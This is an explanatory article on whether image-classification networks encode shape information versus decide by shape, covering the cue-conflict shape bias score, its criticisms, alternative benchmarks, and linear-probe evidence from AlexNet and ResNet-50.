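# Shape information in network representations versus shape bias in network decisions

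## What it means for a network to contain shape information and to decide by shape

Image classifiers assign a picture to one of a fixed list of categories. Since 2012 the leading ones have been neural networks, and for much of that time researchers trained and compared them on ImageNet, a collection whose competition set holds 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. The cues to a photographed object's category include its shape and its surface texture, such as fur or wood grain. People rely heavily on shape, which is why they can name an animal from a line drawing or a glass figurine.

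In the late 2010s, researchers debated whether networks recognize objects by shape. On the common account, networks combine edges into parts and parts into whole objects. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, called this the shape hypothesis. They argued instead for a texture hypothesis, after a style-transfer experiment in which ImageNet-trained networks mostly followed texture when shape and texture conflicted. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that a simple linear classifier could still recover the shape label from the hidden layers of the same kind of network. The two findings are compatible, but explaining why requires defining some terms.

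### How a network turns an image into a class

Most of the early evidence comes from convolutional networks, which pass an image through a chain of layers. Each layer slides small filters over the previous layer's output and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. A unit's receptive field is the region of the image that can affect it. Near the input, receptive fields span a few pixels, so units respond to things like an edge at a certain angle. Deeper units combine the outputs of many earlier ones, so their receptive fields are larger, and some cover most of the image. A deep unit can therefore respond to how distant parts of an object relate to each other, but training may not produce units that do.

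The activations of the hidden layers for an image are the network's representation of that image. The final layer or layers that turn a representation into a class decision are the readout. In ResNet-50, a 50-layer network from 2015 that recurs throughout this literature, the last convolutional stage yields 2,048 channels, each of them a coarse map of responses across the image. The network averages each map over all positions, which leaves a list of 2,048 numbers, z. The readout then computes one score for each class c,

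score(c) = w(c) · z + b(c),

where w(c) is a list of 2,048 learned weights and b(c) a learned constant. A standard function, the softmax, converts the 1,000 scores into probabilities, and the class with the highest one is the network's decision. AlexNet, the 2012 network that started the field's rapid growth, has a longer readout of three fully connected layers.

This arithmetic can lose information between the representation and the decision. Averaging over positions discards the location of each response, so the layout of an object survives only if some channel responded to that layout beforehand. The weights then map 2,048 numbers linearly to 1,000 scores, which leaves at least 1,048 independent directions in which z can change without altering any score. Information that varies only along those directions is present in the network but has no effect on its decision.

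Newer architectures keep the division between representation and readout. Vision transformers cut the image into a grid of patches and pass information between patches by a mechanism called attention, and a readout then computes classes from the final representation. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) compared 86 convolutional, transformer and hybrid models in these terms. Some of these models learned without class labels. Such a model has no ImageNet readout until researchers fit one, so its decisions depend partly on a component that was not part of its original training.

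### Cue-conflict images and the shape bias score

In a photograph of a cat, the shape and the fur both indicate the same class, so a correct answer doesn't show which cue the network used. A cue-conflict image separates the two by combining the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as a cat's shape with an elephant's skin. Researchers usually make these images by style transfer, which keeps the layout of one picture and gives it the surface statistics of another. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmark that Geirhos and colleagues built this way as still the de facto standard for measuring whether a network relies more on shape or texture.

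The benchmark uses 16 broad categories, such as cat, bottle and airplane, in place of ImageNet's 1,000 fine ones. Hermann and colleagues add up the probabilities of all ImageNet classes that belong to each category (tabby cat and Siamese cat, for example) and take the category with the largest sum as the network's answer. Geirhos and colleagues generated 1,280 images, five for each pairing of a shape category with a texture category. The analysis leaves out the 80 images whose shape and texture categories are the same, because they contain no conflict.

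Three percentages summarise the answers. Shape match is the share of cue-conflict images that the network assigns to the shape's category. Texture match is the share that it assigns to the texture's category. Shape bias is the proportion of shape answers among the answers that match either cue:

shape bias = shape match / (shape match + texture match).

Researchers call a network shape-biased if its shape bias is above 50% and texture-biased if it is below 50%. Hermann and colleagues' baseline ResNet-50 had a shape match of 11.7% and a texture match of 48.4%, so its shape bias was 11.7 / 60.1, or 19.5%. The network chose some third category for the remaining 39.9% of images, which the ratio excludes.

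### Encoded, decodable, used

The shape bias score measures a network's decisions. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) objected in *Shape or Texture* that a measurement at the output cannot show how much of an object's shape the hidden layers contain. Much of the confusion comes from treating three claims as one when they need different evidence.

A representation *encodes shape* if it differs systematically between objects of different shape, so that some procedure, however complex, could recover the shape from the activations. This is a weak claim, since even the raw pixels of a photograph encode the shape of everything in it. A person can name the shapes by looking at the photograph, although storing an image as pixels involves no shape recognition.

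Shape is *decodable* if a linear probe can predict it well above chance. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on the activations of a frozen network, whose own weights stay fixed. Hermann and colleagues trained theirs to name the shape category of each cue-conflict image, where guessing among 16 categories succeeds 6.25% of the time. Decodability requires more than encoding because a weighted sum of the activations must be able to extract the information. For example, suppose two units u and v each take the value +1 or −1, and the shape is round exactly when they agree. Together they determine whether the shape is round, but if all four combinations are equally common, a logistic regression on u and v ends with both weights at zero and can only guess.

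A network *uses shape* in a decision if changing the shape, with everything else held fixed, would change the decision. The representation must encode whatever the decision uses, because the readout receives nothing else. But the representation can also encode shape information that the decision does not use. For example, a probe can decode shape perfectly along a direction to which the readout gives no weight.

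### A network with two features

A small example illustrates the difference between containing shape information and deciding by shape. Suppose a network's representation consists of two numbers. The first, s, is +1 for a cat's shape and −1 for an elephant's. The second, t, is +3 for a cat's texture and −3 for an elephant's. The readout adds them, and the network classifies the image as "cat" if the sum is positive and "elephant" if it is negative.

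| Image | s | t | s + t | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat shape, cat texture | +1 | +3 | +4 | cat |
| Elephant shape, elephant texture | −1 | −3 | −4 | elephant |
| Cat shape, elephant texture | +1 | −3 | −2 | elephant |
| Elephant shape, cat texture | −1 | +3 | +2 | cat |

On the first two images, which stand for ordinary photographs, the network seems to use both cues. Each cue pushes the sum towards the right class, and either one alone would be enough. On the two cue-conflict images, the network's answer always matches the texture and never the shape, so texture match is 100%, shape match is 0%, and shape bias is 0%. A probe with weight 1 on s and 0 on t still classifies the shape correctly for all four images.

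Distances in the representation also depend more on texture than on shape. The cat-shaped, cat-textured image lies at (1, 3). It is 2 units from the elephant-shaped image with the same texture, at (−1, 3), and 6 units from the cat-shaped image with elephant texture, at (1, −3). By symmetry, the nearest neighbour of each of the four points has the same texture and a different shape.

Hermann and colleagues ran the corresponding test on real networks. They classified each cue-conflict image by its five nearest neighbours in the representation, excluding neighbours made from the same source pictures. For a ResNet-50 trained with labels, the resulting class matched only the texture for 60.5% of images, only the shape for 4.3%, both for 2.2% and neither for 33.0%. Texture was much less dominant in AlexNet, where the class matched only the texture for 12.6% of images and only the shape for 10.2%.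 It matched neither for 75.8%, so distance can be a poor guide to either cue.

If the toy readout computes 4s + t instead, the cat shape with elephant texture scores 4 − 3 = +1 and the elephant shape with cat texture scores −1. Shape bias rises from 0% to 100%, although the representation is the same. Shape bias therefore depends on both the representation and the readout.

A readout that uses t alone agrees with s + t on every image in the table, and its shape bias is also 0%. The two networks behave differently only when the texture disappears and t falls to 0. Then s + t is +1 or −1 and gives the right answer by shape, whereas t alone gives a score of 0 and no answer. So whether the original network "uses" shape depends on the images, because shape never changes its answer on these cue-conflict images but fully determines it on textureless ones.

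Probing is easier in this example than in a real network, because shape has its own noise-free coordinate. A real network spreads information over thousands of units, and researchers must find the relevant direction from a limited number of images.

### The latency problem

*Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (Baker, Lu and colleagues, 2018) used the term "the latency problem" for the worry that a network might contain shape information that other information outweighs in its decisions. Earlier evidence about the role of shape was mixed. Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck had reported in 2016 that networks could name about 40% of object silhouettes, which is hard to do without some information about shape. Other groups had produced images with no object shape that networks assigned to a class with high confidence, and others had removed the object from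 photographs and found that networks still classified them better than chance from the background alone.

Baker and colleagues pointed out that if altering the texture or background disrupts a network's answers, this shows that shape does not predominate, but not that shape information is absent. It may still be "latent in the system", available to the network but outweighed by other cues. When texture and shape nearly always agree in the training set, training does not reward relying on one over the other, so sensitivity to texture may reflect a sound use of the information in the photographs. Showing that shape information is absent requires tests in which no other cue competes with shape, so they used glass figurines, outlines and altered silhouettes.

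They also distinguish three questions, which are whether networks trained in the ordinary way use shape in their decisions, whether different training could make them do so, and whether formal analysis of the computations could establish what kinds of shape a network can extract at all. Their experiments address only the first, so their title describes trained networks (AlexNet and VGG-19, a 19-layer network from 2014) and leaves open what a convolutional network could learn.

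Baker and colleagues argued that experiments which seemed to show networks using shape had not tested which kind of shape information the networks used.

### Pieces of contour and whole objects

A local contour fragment is a short piece of edge with its orientation and curvature, regardless of where it lies on the object. Global shape is the spatial arrangement of the object's parts and outline as a whole. Baker and colleagues note that a network can respond to a hammer's claw from local fragments alone, by registering a few edge orientations close together in a certain relation, which convolutional filters do readily. The hammer's proportions and the claw's position at one end of the shaft are part of its global shape. A classifier that only added up evidence from fragments would respond to the hammer's shape in the local sense, but it would also accept a hammer with its claw halfway down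 the handle.

People can recognise objects from very little local shape information. The psychologist Fred Attneave drew a cat with every curve between a few key points straightened out, and people still recognise it at once. Straightening the curves changed almost all of the local fragments but kept their arrangement.

Doshi and colleagues call the global kind configural shape, a term they use for any computation in which the precise arrangement of parts affects how a system represents an object's appearance or identity. Texture does not depend on precise arrangement, so a patch of gravel still looks like the same gravel after its pebbles move, as long as the overall statistics stay the same.

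Researchers disagree about where to draw the line between shape and texture, and several disputes in this literature are partly about definitions.

| Source | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|
| Geirhos and colleagues | All contours that describe an object's 3D form, including those inside the outline | An image region whose statistics are the same throughout |
| Islam and colleagues | The object's 2D silhouette, whatever its class | The surface pattern that style transfer applies to a photograph |
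| Kim and colleagues | Non-repeating geometric structure, both the overall form and distinctive local parts | A pattern that repeats consistently within patches of various sizes |
| Hermann and colleagues | The shape label of each test set, for instance a large letter drawn out of small ones | Natural surfaces, small repeated units or surface noise |

Geirhos and colleagues define a crowd of bottles as a texture, though a single bottle has a shape, so some of their texture images are full of bottle outlines. They make their cue-conflict images with style transfer, which separates shape from texture in a different way. It takes "content" from a pretrained network's activations at each position, and "style" from the Gram matrix, which records how strongly each pair of channels responds together, summed over all positions. In a cue-conflict experiment, "shape" is therefore in practice whatever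 the content term preserves. Kim and colleagues object that content and style are internal quantities of the transfer model and may not match what a human viewer would call shape and texture.

Whether two objects have the same shape can depend on how shape is defined. In Kim and colleagues' example, an iPod and a comic book share a rectangular outline but differ in local structure. If shape means silhouette, the two have practically the same shape, and a network that told them apart would have to use something other than shape.

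## What the shape bias score records and what it hides

Geirhos and colleagues designed the experiment behind the shape bias score after simpler tests gave ambiguous results. They first showed people and four ImageNet-trained networks the same 160 objects as photographs, black silhouettes and edge drawings. Both groups named almost all of the photographs, but the networks did much worse than people on silhouettes, and the gap was wider on edge drawings. The networks may have done worse because the texture was missing, or because they fail on any picture that looks unlike their training photographs, a problem called domain shift. To try to separate these explanations, the researchers made cue-conflict images, in which shape and texture disagree but the image statistics stay roughly natural.

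The shapes came from the 160 photographs, ten per category, and the textures from 48 other images, three per category. All four networks classified every source image correctly. Ten people saw each cue-conflict image for a fraction of a second, then a noise pattern, and then clicked one of 16 category icons. The instructions did not mention shape or texture and said that there was no right or wrong answer.

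People chose the shape in 95.9% of the answers that matched either cue, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet (a 2014 convolutional network), 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. A ResNet-101 trained on Open Images, a different photograph collection, favored texture to a similar degree. Geirhos and colleagues then built Stylized-ImageNet, a copy of ImageNet with each image in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicts the class. Training on it raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%.

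The network percentages depend on details of training. Hermann and colleagues tested their own copies of two of these architectures on the same cue-conflict images and obtained 28.2% for AlexNet and 11.2% for VGG-16. A gap of ten points between networks from different papers may therefore have little to do with their architectures.

### What the ratio discards

Shape bias depends only on the ratio of shape match to texture match. If r is that ratio, then

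shape bias = r / (1 + r).

The shape bias score doesn't change when the shape match and texture match percentages are multiplied by the same factor. Kim and colleagues give the example of one network with 8% shape match and 2% texture match and another with 80% and 20%. Both have a shape bias of 80%, but the second recognizes ten times as many of the shapes.

Something similar happens with real networks. Hermann and colleagues compared networks whose hidden layers were trained on different tasks. They froze the convolutional layers, trained a new readout on ImageNet labels, and tested the networks on cue-conflict images. In the rotation task, a network predicts whether an image has been turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. Exemplar training and SimCLR (2020) teach a network to give similar representations to altered copies of the same image. The table shows six of their networks, with the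 share of images where the network's answer matched neither cue calculated from the other two percentages.

| Network and training | Shape match | Texture match | Neither | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, class labels | 17.5% | 41.2% | 41.3% | 29.8% | 57.0% |
| AlexNet, exemplar | 12.6% | 29.5% | 57.9% | 29.9% | 37.2% |
| ResNet-50, class labels | 13.5% | 48.2% | 38.3% | 21.9% | 75.8% |
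| ResNet-50, rotation | 14.2% | 29.8% | 56.0% | 32.3% | 44.4% |
| ResNet-50, SimCLR | 17.3% | 29.4% | 53.3% | 37.0% | 69.2% |
| ResNet-50, class labels with SimCLR's image alterations | 23.1% | 34.0% | 42.9% | 40.4% | 76.3% |

The two AlexNets have nearly the same shape bias, although the exemplar-trained one matched fewer shapes and fewer textures. The label-trained AlexNet and the SimCLR ResNet-50 differ in shape matches by 0.2 percentage points, or two or three images out of 1,200, but their shape bias differs by more than seven points because the SimCLR network matched texture less often.

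Rotation training raises ResNet-50's shape bias score from 21.9% to 32.3%, but nearly all of the increase comes from a fall in texture match. Shape match rose by only 0.7 points, to 14.2%. If texture match had stayed at 48.2%, the score would have been 14.2 / 62.4, or 22.8%. The network assigned most of the images that no longer matched texture to a category that matched neither shape nor texture. Hermann and colleagues suggest that texture features that look the same at every angle are useless for predicting rotation, so the network is less likely to learn them.

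A higher score can also accompany better recognition of shape. The network in the last row of the table was trained with class labels on images with the crops, colour changes and blur that SimCLR uses. Its shape match was 23.1%, against 13.5% for ordinary label training, and its ImageNet accuracy was slightly higher. Its score is only 3.4 points above the SimCLR network's, although their shape matches differ by nearly six points.

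A network that recognizes nothing can also have a shape bias of 50%. Each category supplies the shape of 75 conflict images and the texture of another 75, so a network that answered "cat" to every image would have a shape match of 6.25% and a texture match of 6.25%. Random guessing gives the same result on average. Damage to a texture-biased network can therefore raise its score towards 50%.

This may be what happened when Kim and colleagues tested quantized ResNets, whose weights and activations use fewer bits to save memory and computation. As they reduced precision from 32 bits to 2, shape bias on the cue-conflict images rose while ImageNet accuracy fell. On separate tests of shape and texture recognition, the networks got worse at both.

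### Whether the images contain the intended cues

Separate percentages would solve the problem with the ratio, but they would still depend on what is in the images. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that style transfer copies colour and pieces of local shape, such as contours and parts of silhouettes, along with texture. In one of their examples, an image with a boat's shape and a chair's texture contains recognisable bits of chair. A network that answers "chair" may be responding to those bits, which are shape information under most definitions.

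Kim and colleagues tested for leakage by measuring, for each of the 16 categories, how often networks named the shape in cue-conflict images and how often the same networks named plain silhouettes and edge drawings. If style transfer preserves shape, a category that is easy in one test should tend to be easy in the others. Accuracy on the cue-conflict shapes correlated mainly with accuracy on edge drawings, not on silhouettes. Accuracy on the textures also correlated with the shape measures, as it would if shape leaked into the textures. With only 16 categories, some of which may be easy to recognize from any cue, these correlations are suggestive at best. Still, they raise the possibility that "shape" in this benchmark is largely local contour fragments, in which case a network could have a high shape bias without using global shape.

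The shape and texture cues also differ in strength. Style transfer has no setting that makes them equally visible, and Kim and colleagues show an image in which elephant skin almost completely hides a keyboard. The choice of categories adds to the problem. The 16 categories came from earlier work on how well people and networks recognize degraded images, and many have distinctive outlines but plain surfaces. Boats and cars, for example, both have smooth metal surfaces, so texture does little to distinguish them.

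People have trouble with the textures as well. In a control experiment, Geirhos and colleagues told ten participants to ignore shape and name the texture. The participants still chose the shape much of the time, so Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people find shape extremely difficult to ignore. Hermann and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that the participants had named the texture correctly on only 14.2% of images, where chance is 6.25%. That result fits the original interpretation, but it also fits the simpler explanation that many of the textures are hard to identify.

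A later survey gives some support to the simpler one. Kim and colleagues showed 22 people example images of each category and then asked them to name both the shape and the texture in cue-conflict images. They named 78% of the shapes and 42% of the textures. The survey also measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict. Kappa was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture, so people often disagreed about the texture even when they were trying to name it.

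Networks may have an advantage here. Hermann and colleagues point out that style transfer uses the features of an ImageNet-trained network to define texture, so the images are not independent of the kind of model they test. A pattern can match the statistics of clock faces in such a network without looking much like clocks to a person. Hermann and colleagues' baseline ResNet-50 matched the texture on 48.4% of images, slightly more than the people in the later survey did.

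Burgert and colleagues raise a separate concern about the human result. Participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which could have steered them towards shape when they were unsure. Burgert and colleagues avoided this in their own experiment by using written category names. The icons alone seem unlikely to have produced a figure as high as 95.9%, but they could have widened the gap between people and networks.

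### Texture outside the object

Style transfer repaints the whole image, so the texture covers the background as well as the object. Burgert and colleagues argue that this favours texture in networks that average their responses over positions, as ResNet-50 does. Suppose an object fills a third of the image and a channel responds equally strongly wherever there is elephant skin. The channel's average response is three times as large when the skin covers the whole image as when it covers only the object, but the object's shape appears only once in both cases.

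As a control in the original paper, Geirhos and colleagues also made conflict images by cutting textures to the outline of an object and leaving the rest white. People still mostly chose the shape, and the networks showed a weaker texture bias than on the style-transfer images. Geirhos and colleagues consider these results harder to interpret, because the cut-out images separate shape from texture less cleanly, and report them only in the appendix.

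Doshi and colleagues ran a larger version of the comparison on 86 networks. They used cue-conflict images with the background texture masked out, and a version of the score that adjusts for each network's baseline accuracy on shapes. Because they tested the same networks in both conditions, any difference had to come from the images. Removing the background texture raised scores consistently and substantially, by about as much as training on stylized images raises the scores of ordinary networks.

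The score rose here without any change to the features, so a higher score isn't enough to show that a network has better shape features. The smaller area of texture may not account for the whole increase, because the mask also gives the object a crisp outline that the standard image lacks, which probably makes its shape easier to see. Either way, the score depends on how much of each cue an image contains, and nobody has a principled way to set that amount.

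Doshi and colleagues also examined which parts of an image most affected the answers of a ResNet-50 trained on stylized images. These were often small, texture-rich fragments, and rarely the whole object. Such a network can have a high shape bias because it has stopped responding to surface texture, yet still base its answers on local evidence. Across the 86 networks, shape bias correlated only moderately (r = 0.64) with performance on their anagram test, which requires a network to use the arrangement of an object's parts.

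### Scoring shape and texture separately

The usual analysis also ignores every ImageNet class outside the 16 categories. Kim and colleagues describe a network whose three most probable classes are, in order, rabbit, cat and dog. The network's decision is "rabbit", but if rabbit is not an allowed answer, the analysis records "cat". If the image has the shape of a cat, this counts as a shape match.

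Restricting the list of labels raised average accuracy across a set of ImageNet-trained convolutional networks from 4% to 20% on shape and from 21% to 30% on texture. With either list, the networks failed to name most of the shapes. Shape bias may barely change for a single network. ResNet-50's was 19.4% with all labels and 22.2% with the restricted list.

Kim and colleagues built a replacement, REFINED-BIAS, that presents shape and texture in separate images. Ten of its 20 categories have a distinctive shape, such as hourglass, and ten have a distinctive texture, such as strawberry or cheetah. Each category has 300 images. For a shape image, a program isolates the object, blurs its surface and draws the remaining contours in white on black. For a texture image, it cuts patches from inside the object, away from the outline, and rearranges them. The 66 people surveyed were 99% accurate on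 the shapes and 87% accurate on the textures, with kappas of 0.98 and 0.80. The convolutional networks correctly classified 46% of the shapes and 63% of the textures when all labels were allowed.

The benchmark scores each cue by the rank of the correct label. If r(i) is the position of the correct label in the network's ordering of all labels for image i, then

sensitivity = (1/N) × sum of 1/r(i) over the N images.

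Sensitivity is the average of 1/rank across images, where rank is the position of the correct answer in the network's ordered predictions. If the correct answer ranks 1st, 2nd and 100th on three images, sensitivity is (1 + 1/2 + 1/100) / 3, or about 0.50, whereas ordinary accuracy would be 33%. Shape preference is shape sensitivity divided by the sum of shape sensitivity and texture sensitivity.

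Kim and colleagues applied both benchmarks to 32 versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in how they were trained. Four of them show how much the results can differ.

| ResNet-50 training | Shape bias on cue-conflict images | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 22.2% | 0.563 | 0.568 |
| Mixed augmentation | 19.8% | 0.853 | 0.678 |
| ImageNet and Stylized-ImageNet | 36.6% | 0.725 | 0.514 |
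| Strong adversarial training | 73.8% | 0.429 | 0.503 |

Mixed augmentation blends training images, pastes parts of one into another or masks regions. Adversarial training adds small perturbations, chosen to cause mistakes, to the training images. The adversarially trained network has by far the highest shape bias of the four networks, and the mixed-augmentation network has the lowest. The ranking is reversed for shape sensitivity, where the mixed-augmentation network is highest and the adversarially trained network is lowest. All eight mixed-augmentation networks in the study had a lower shape bias than the standard network and a higher sensitivity to both cues.

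The ranking of architectures can also reverse between the two measures. AlexNet is more shape-biased than ResNet-50 on cue-conflict images (26.4% against 22.2%), but less sensitive to shape on the separate images (0.362 against 0.563). It is therefore difficult to treat AlexNet's higher shape bias, which Geirhos and colleagues also found, as a sign that earlier networks were better at recognizing shapes.

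On cue-conflict images, higher ImageNet accuracy goes with a stronger texture preference among ResNet-50s trained in different ways, but with a stronger shape preference among different architectures. On the new benchmark's separate images, accuracy among the ResNet-50s rises with sensitivity to shape and to texture. For OpenCLIP networks, which learn from images paired with captions, the cue-conflict test found a significant preference in one of three cases, while the new test found a shape preference in all three. DINOv2, a 2023 family that learns from images alone, also showed a shape preference on the new images. In both families, higher sensitivity to either cue went with higher accuracy.

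These results call for caution because each REFINED-BIAS image contains only one cue, so a network never has to choose between cues. The "preference" score compares how well a network does on two sets of images from different categories, which is not what the cue-conflict test measures. White contours on black are also very different from photographs, so shape sensitivity may partly reflect how well a network tolerates unusual images. Geirhos and colleagues turned to cue-conflict images because of this domain shift. Kim and colleagues reply that their networks recognize far more of the new images, but some of that gain comes from choosing categories that are easy to identify from one cue.

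The validation is also somewhat circular, because Kim and colleagues judged the benchmark by whether it matched their own expectations. They expected four kinds of training to raise shape preference and adversarial training to have no effect, and the benchmark showed all five results. When they reran the test on categories without a distinctive shape or texture, none of the four expected increases was statistically significant, and adversarial training did have a significant effect. So the result depends on the choice of categories, as it did in the older benchmark. I expect the finding that one ratio cannot replace two measurements to survive this objection, because it follows from the arithmetic.

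### The case for keeping the score

Geirhos and colleagues designed the cue-conflict test to find out which cue determines a network's answer when shape and texture point to different classes, a narrower question than many of the test's critics ask. For that purpose, it is reasonable to exclude images where the answer matched neither cue, since those answers don't show which cue prevailed. Geirhos and colleagues also plotted the proportion of answers that matched either cue beside the ratio, and warned that a substantial fraction of the images seemed hard for both people and networks to recognize. Later comparisons that report only the ratio can mislead because they omit this context.

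People and networks also saw the same images, so one cue being stronger than the other in some images cannot by itself explain why people mostly answered with the shape and networks with the texture. Background texture may affect networks more than people, and the icons affected only people, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But ResNet-50's answers followed texture about three and a half times as often as shape, and networks of very different depth and width showed the same tendency. Doshi and colleagues, whose masked images are among the strongest evidence against the usual interpretation, still call shape bias "a valuable comparative diagnostic" of preference between competing cues, but they object to using it as the only evidence that a network represents shape well.

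Burgert and colleagues question whether a network's choice between conflicting cues reveals much about how it recognizes ordinary photographs. A network may follow one cue in a conflict because that cue is more salient in the image, but depend on a different one for photographs, where the cues agree. Their experiments, which remove one cue at a time, suggest that a standard ResNet-50 depends mainly on local shape. This result and the cue-conflict result can both be true, because they concern different images and different questions.

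The original paper used the score as evidence about representations, the purpose for which it is weakest. Its abstract says that ResNet-50 "learns a texture-based representation on ImageNet". But the cue-conflict experiment recorded only the network's answers, which depend on the readout as well as the representation.

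## Reading shape out of texture-biased networks with linear probes

Hermann and colleagues trained linear probes on the hidden layers of two frozen ImageNet-trained networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, to classify either the shape or the texture of cue-conflict images. A probe on ResNet-50's last convolutional layer classified the shape correctly for 66.2% of images, whereas the network's own output matched the shape for only 15.7%.

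### The probes and their test images

Each probe was a logistic regression with one output for each of the 16 categories, the same linear form as ResNet-50's readout. Chance accuracy was 6.25%.

The two networks that Hermann and colleagues probed were trained on centre crops of ImageNet images. Standard training uses random crops, which can cover as little as 8% of a photograph and so cut off most of an object's outline. Centre crops raised their ResNet-50's shape bias from 21.7% to 25.9% and lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 76.3% to 70.6%. A standard ResNet-50 might therefore yield somewhat less shape information than the one they probed.

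The last convolutional layer of ResNet-50 has 2,048 channels, each a 7 × 7 map, for a total of 100,352 numbers. A 16-way probe on that layer has about 1.6 million weights but was trained on only about 716 images. With so many weights, a probe can fit almost any labelling of those images, so only its accuracy on new images is informative. For each layer and task, Hermann and colleagues found a learning rate that trained the probe effectively, then searched over weight decay, a penalty on large weights that discourages memorizing.

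The accuracy is an average over five splits of the 1,200 images. Each split held out one shape exemplar and one texture exemplar (the source pictures from which style transfer made the images), but no whole category. This is meant to prevent the probe from succeeding just by remembering one photograph of a cat.

The test sets averaged 483 images, or 40.3% of the data, which suggests that the separation was only partial. If a split holds out one of the ten shape pictures and one of the three texture pictures in each category, and tests on every image that uses either, the expected share is 1 − (9/10 × 2/3), or 40%. In that case, three quarters of the test images would use a shape picture that also appeared in training with other textures, but only a sixth would use a texture picture that appeared in training. The shape test would then be easier than the texture test. This would affect comparisons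 between shape and texture accuracy more than comparisons of the same cue across layers, which use the same test images.

### What the probes recovered

| Network | Cue | Probe accuracy | Match in the network's own decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Shape | 77.9% | 19.3% |
| AlexNet | Texture | 65.6% | 32.1% |
| ResNet-50, before pooling | Shape | 66.2% | 15.7% |
| ResNet-50, before pooling | Texture | 80.9% | 44.9% |

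Both networks make texture-biased decisions, with a shape bias of 37.5% for AlexNet and 25.9% for ResNet-50. Yet shape can be decoded from both at more than ten times the chance rate, and in AlexNet it is more decodable than texture. The easier shape test may account for some of AlexNet's 12-point difference between shape and texture decoding, but it can't explain why texture is more decodable than shape in ResNet-50 on the same splits.

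The two probes for a network also succeeded on many of the same images. In ResNet-50 the two accuracies sum to 147.1%, so both probes must have been right on at least 47.1% of the test images. For AlexNet the minimum is 43.5%. Linear probes could recover both labels from the activations for those images, although the network can give only one answer per image.

Hermann and colleagues also probed AlexNet layer by layer. Shape was more decodable than texture throughout the convolutional layers, though texture became steadily easier to decode with depth. In the fully connected layers, shape accuracy fell while texture accuracy kept rising. ResNet-50 also lost decodable shape information in its final stages. The 66.2% figure comes from before the pooling step, so it overstates how much shape information reaches ResNet-50's final layer.

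### Why the comparison with decisions is not like for like

Only part of the gap between 66.2% and 15.7% can be shape information that ResNet-50 has and ignores, because the probe and the network's readout learned different tasks from different images. The probe was trained on cue-conflict images with shape labels and tested on images from the same collection. The network was trained on photographs with 1,000 labels, and its training included no style-transferred images. Its unfamiliarity with them must account for some of the gap, since the texture probe also beat the network's texture match, by 36 points.

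The probe's training images also discouraged reliance on texture. Every shape in the cue-conflict images appears with many textures, so texture doesn't help the probe predict shape.

Another experiment in the same paper comes closer to a fair comparison. Hermann and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the last pooling layer of a frozen AlexNet, using ImageNet photographs and labels. On cue-conflict images, its shape match was 18.2% and its texture match was 36.5%, similar to AlexNet's usual three-layer readout (17.5% and 41.2%). The comparison is still loose because this AlexNet was a separate copy trained on random crops. Even so, a linear readout of AlexNet's convolutional features was texture-biased when trained on photographs, while a linear probe of such features classified most shapes correctly when trained on cue-conflict images. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from the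 readout's training data, since a linear readout can produce either result.

*Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) tested the effect of the training images more directly by keeping the features frozen and varying how reliably texture predicted the label in the probe's training set. In a ten-class digit test, probes followed texture more often as it became a better predictor. When texture matched the label only 10% of the time (chance level), accuracy on conflict images was 57 percentage points higher on average than when texture always matched, and texture choices were 93 points lower. Digits with added textures are a much simpler case than photographs, but the result makes it hard to attribute a probe's preference for one cue to the representation alone.

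### How the later layers could lose shape

Pooling in ResNet-50 replaces each 7 × 7 map with its average. A probe on the averages is a special case of a probe on the full maps that gives all 49 positions of a channel the same weight, so in principle averaging cannot make anything more decodable. It can make a cue easier to learn from a few hundred images, because the probe has 1/49 as many weights to estimate.

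A channel that responds to the claw of a hammer might give responses of 1, 0 and 0 at three positions when the claw is at the end of the shaft, and 0, 1 and 0 when it is halfway down. A probe with separate weights for each position can tell the two objects apart. Averaging over the positions gives 1/3 for both, so this channel no longer distinguishes them.

Averaging over positions preserves texture better than contours, particularly in cue-conflict images, where texture covers the whole picture. Suppose a texture channel gives a signal of 1 at all 49 positions, each with independent noise of the same size. The average still has a signal of 1, while the noise shrinks by a factor of 7. If a contour fragment produces a signal at only one position, averaging divides that signal by 49 and the noise by 7, so the signal-to-noise ratio falls by a factor of 7. Real noise is correlated between neighbouring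 positions, so averaging reduces it by less than this.

AlexNet has no such averaging step. Its three fully connected layers convert the 9,216 numbers from the last pooling layer into 4,096, then another 4,096, and finally 1,000 class scores. Each layer computes weighted sums, and the first two then replace negative results with zero. If a layer's weights nearly cancel along a direction that carries shape, later layers receive little of that shape information. ImageNet training may well produce such weights, since many of its classes are dog breeds with similar outlines. Hermann and colleagues suggest the dog breeds as a possible cause of texture bias in general, but the decoding experiment doesn't test whether the breeds explain the loss of shape information in these layers.

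A readout can also cancel information that reaches it intact. Shu (2026), in *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?*, changed the background texture of pet photographs and tracked the effect through the 512 channels before the final layer of a ResNet-18. In 248 of 444 images, individual channels reinforced each other overall, but the channels with positive weights and those with negative weights pushed the class score in opposite directions. The cancellation was usually slight, and Shu's measure for the two groups was 0.906, where 1 means no interaction and 0 means complete cancellation. Object shape could be cancelled in the same way, but this experiment tested only background texture.

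### How prominent each cue is

A linear probe can give a large weight to a direction in which the activations barely vary. The nearest-neighbour test described earlier instead weights all units equally when it computes the distance between two images, so it measures how much each cue contributes to their overall similarity.

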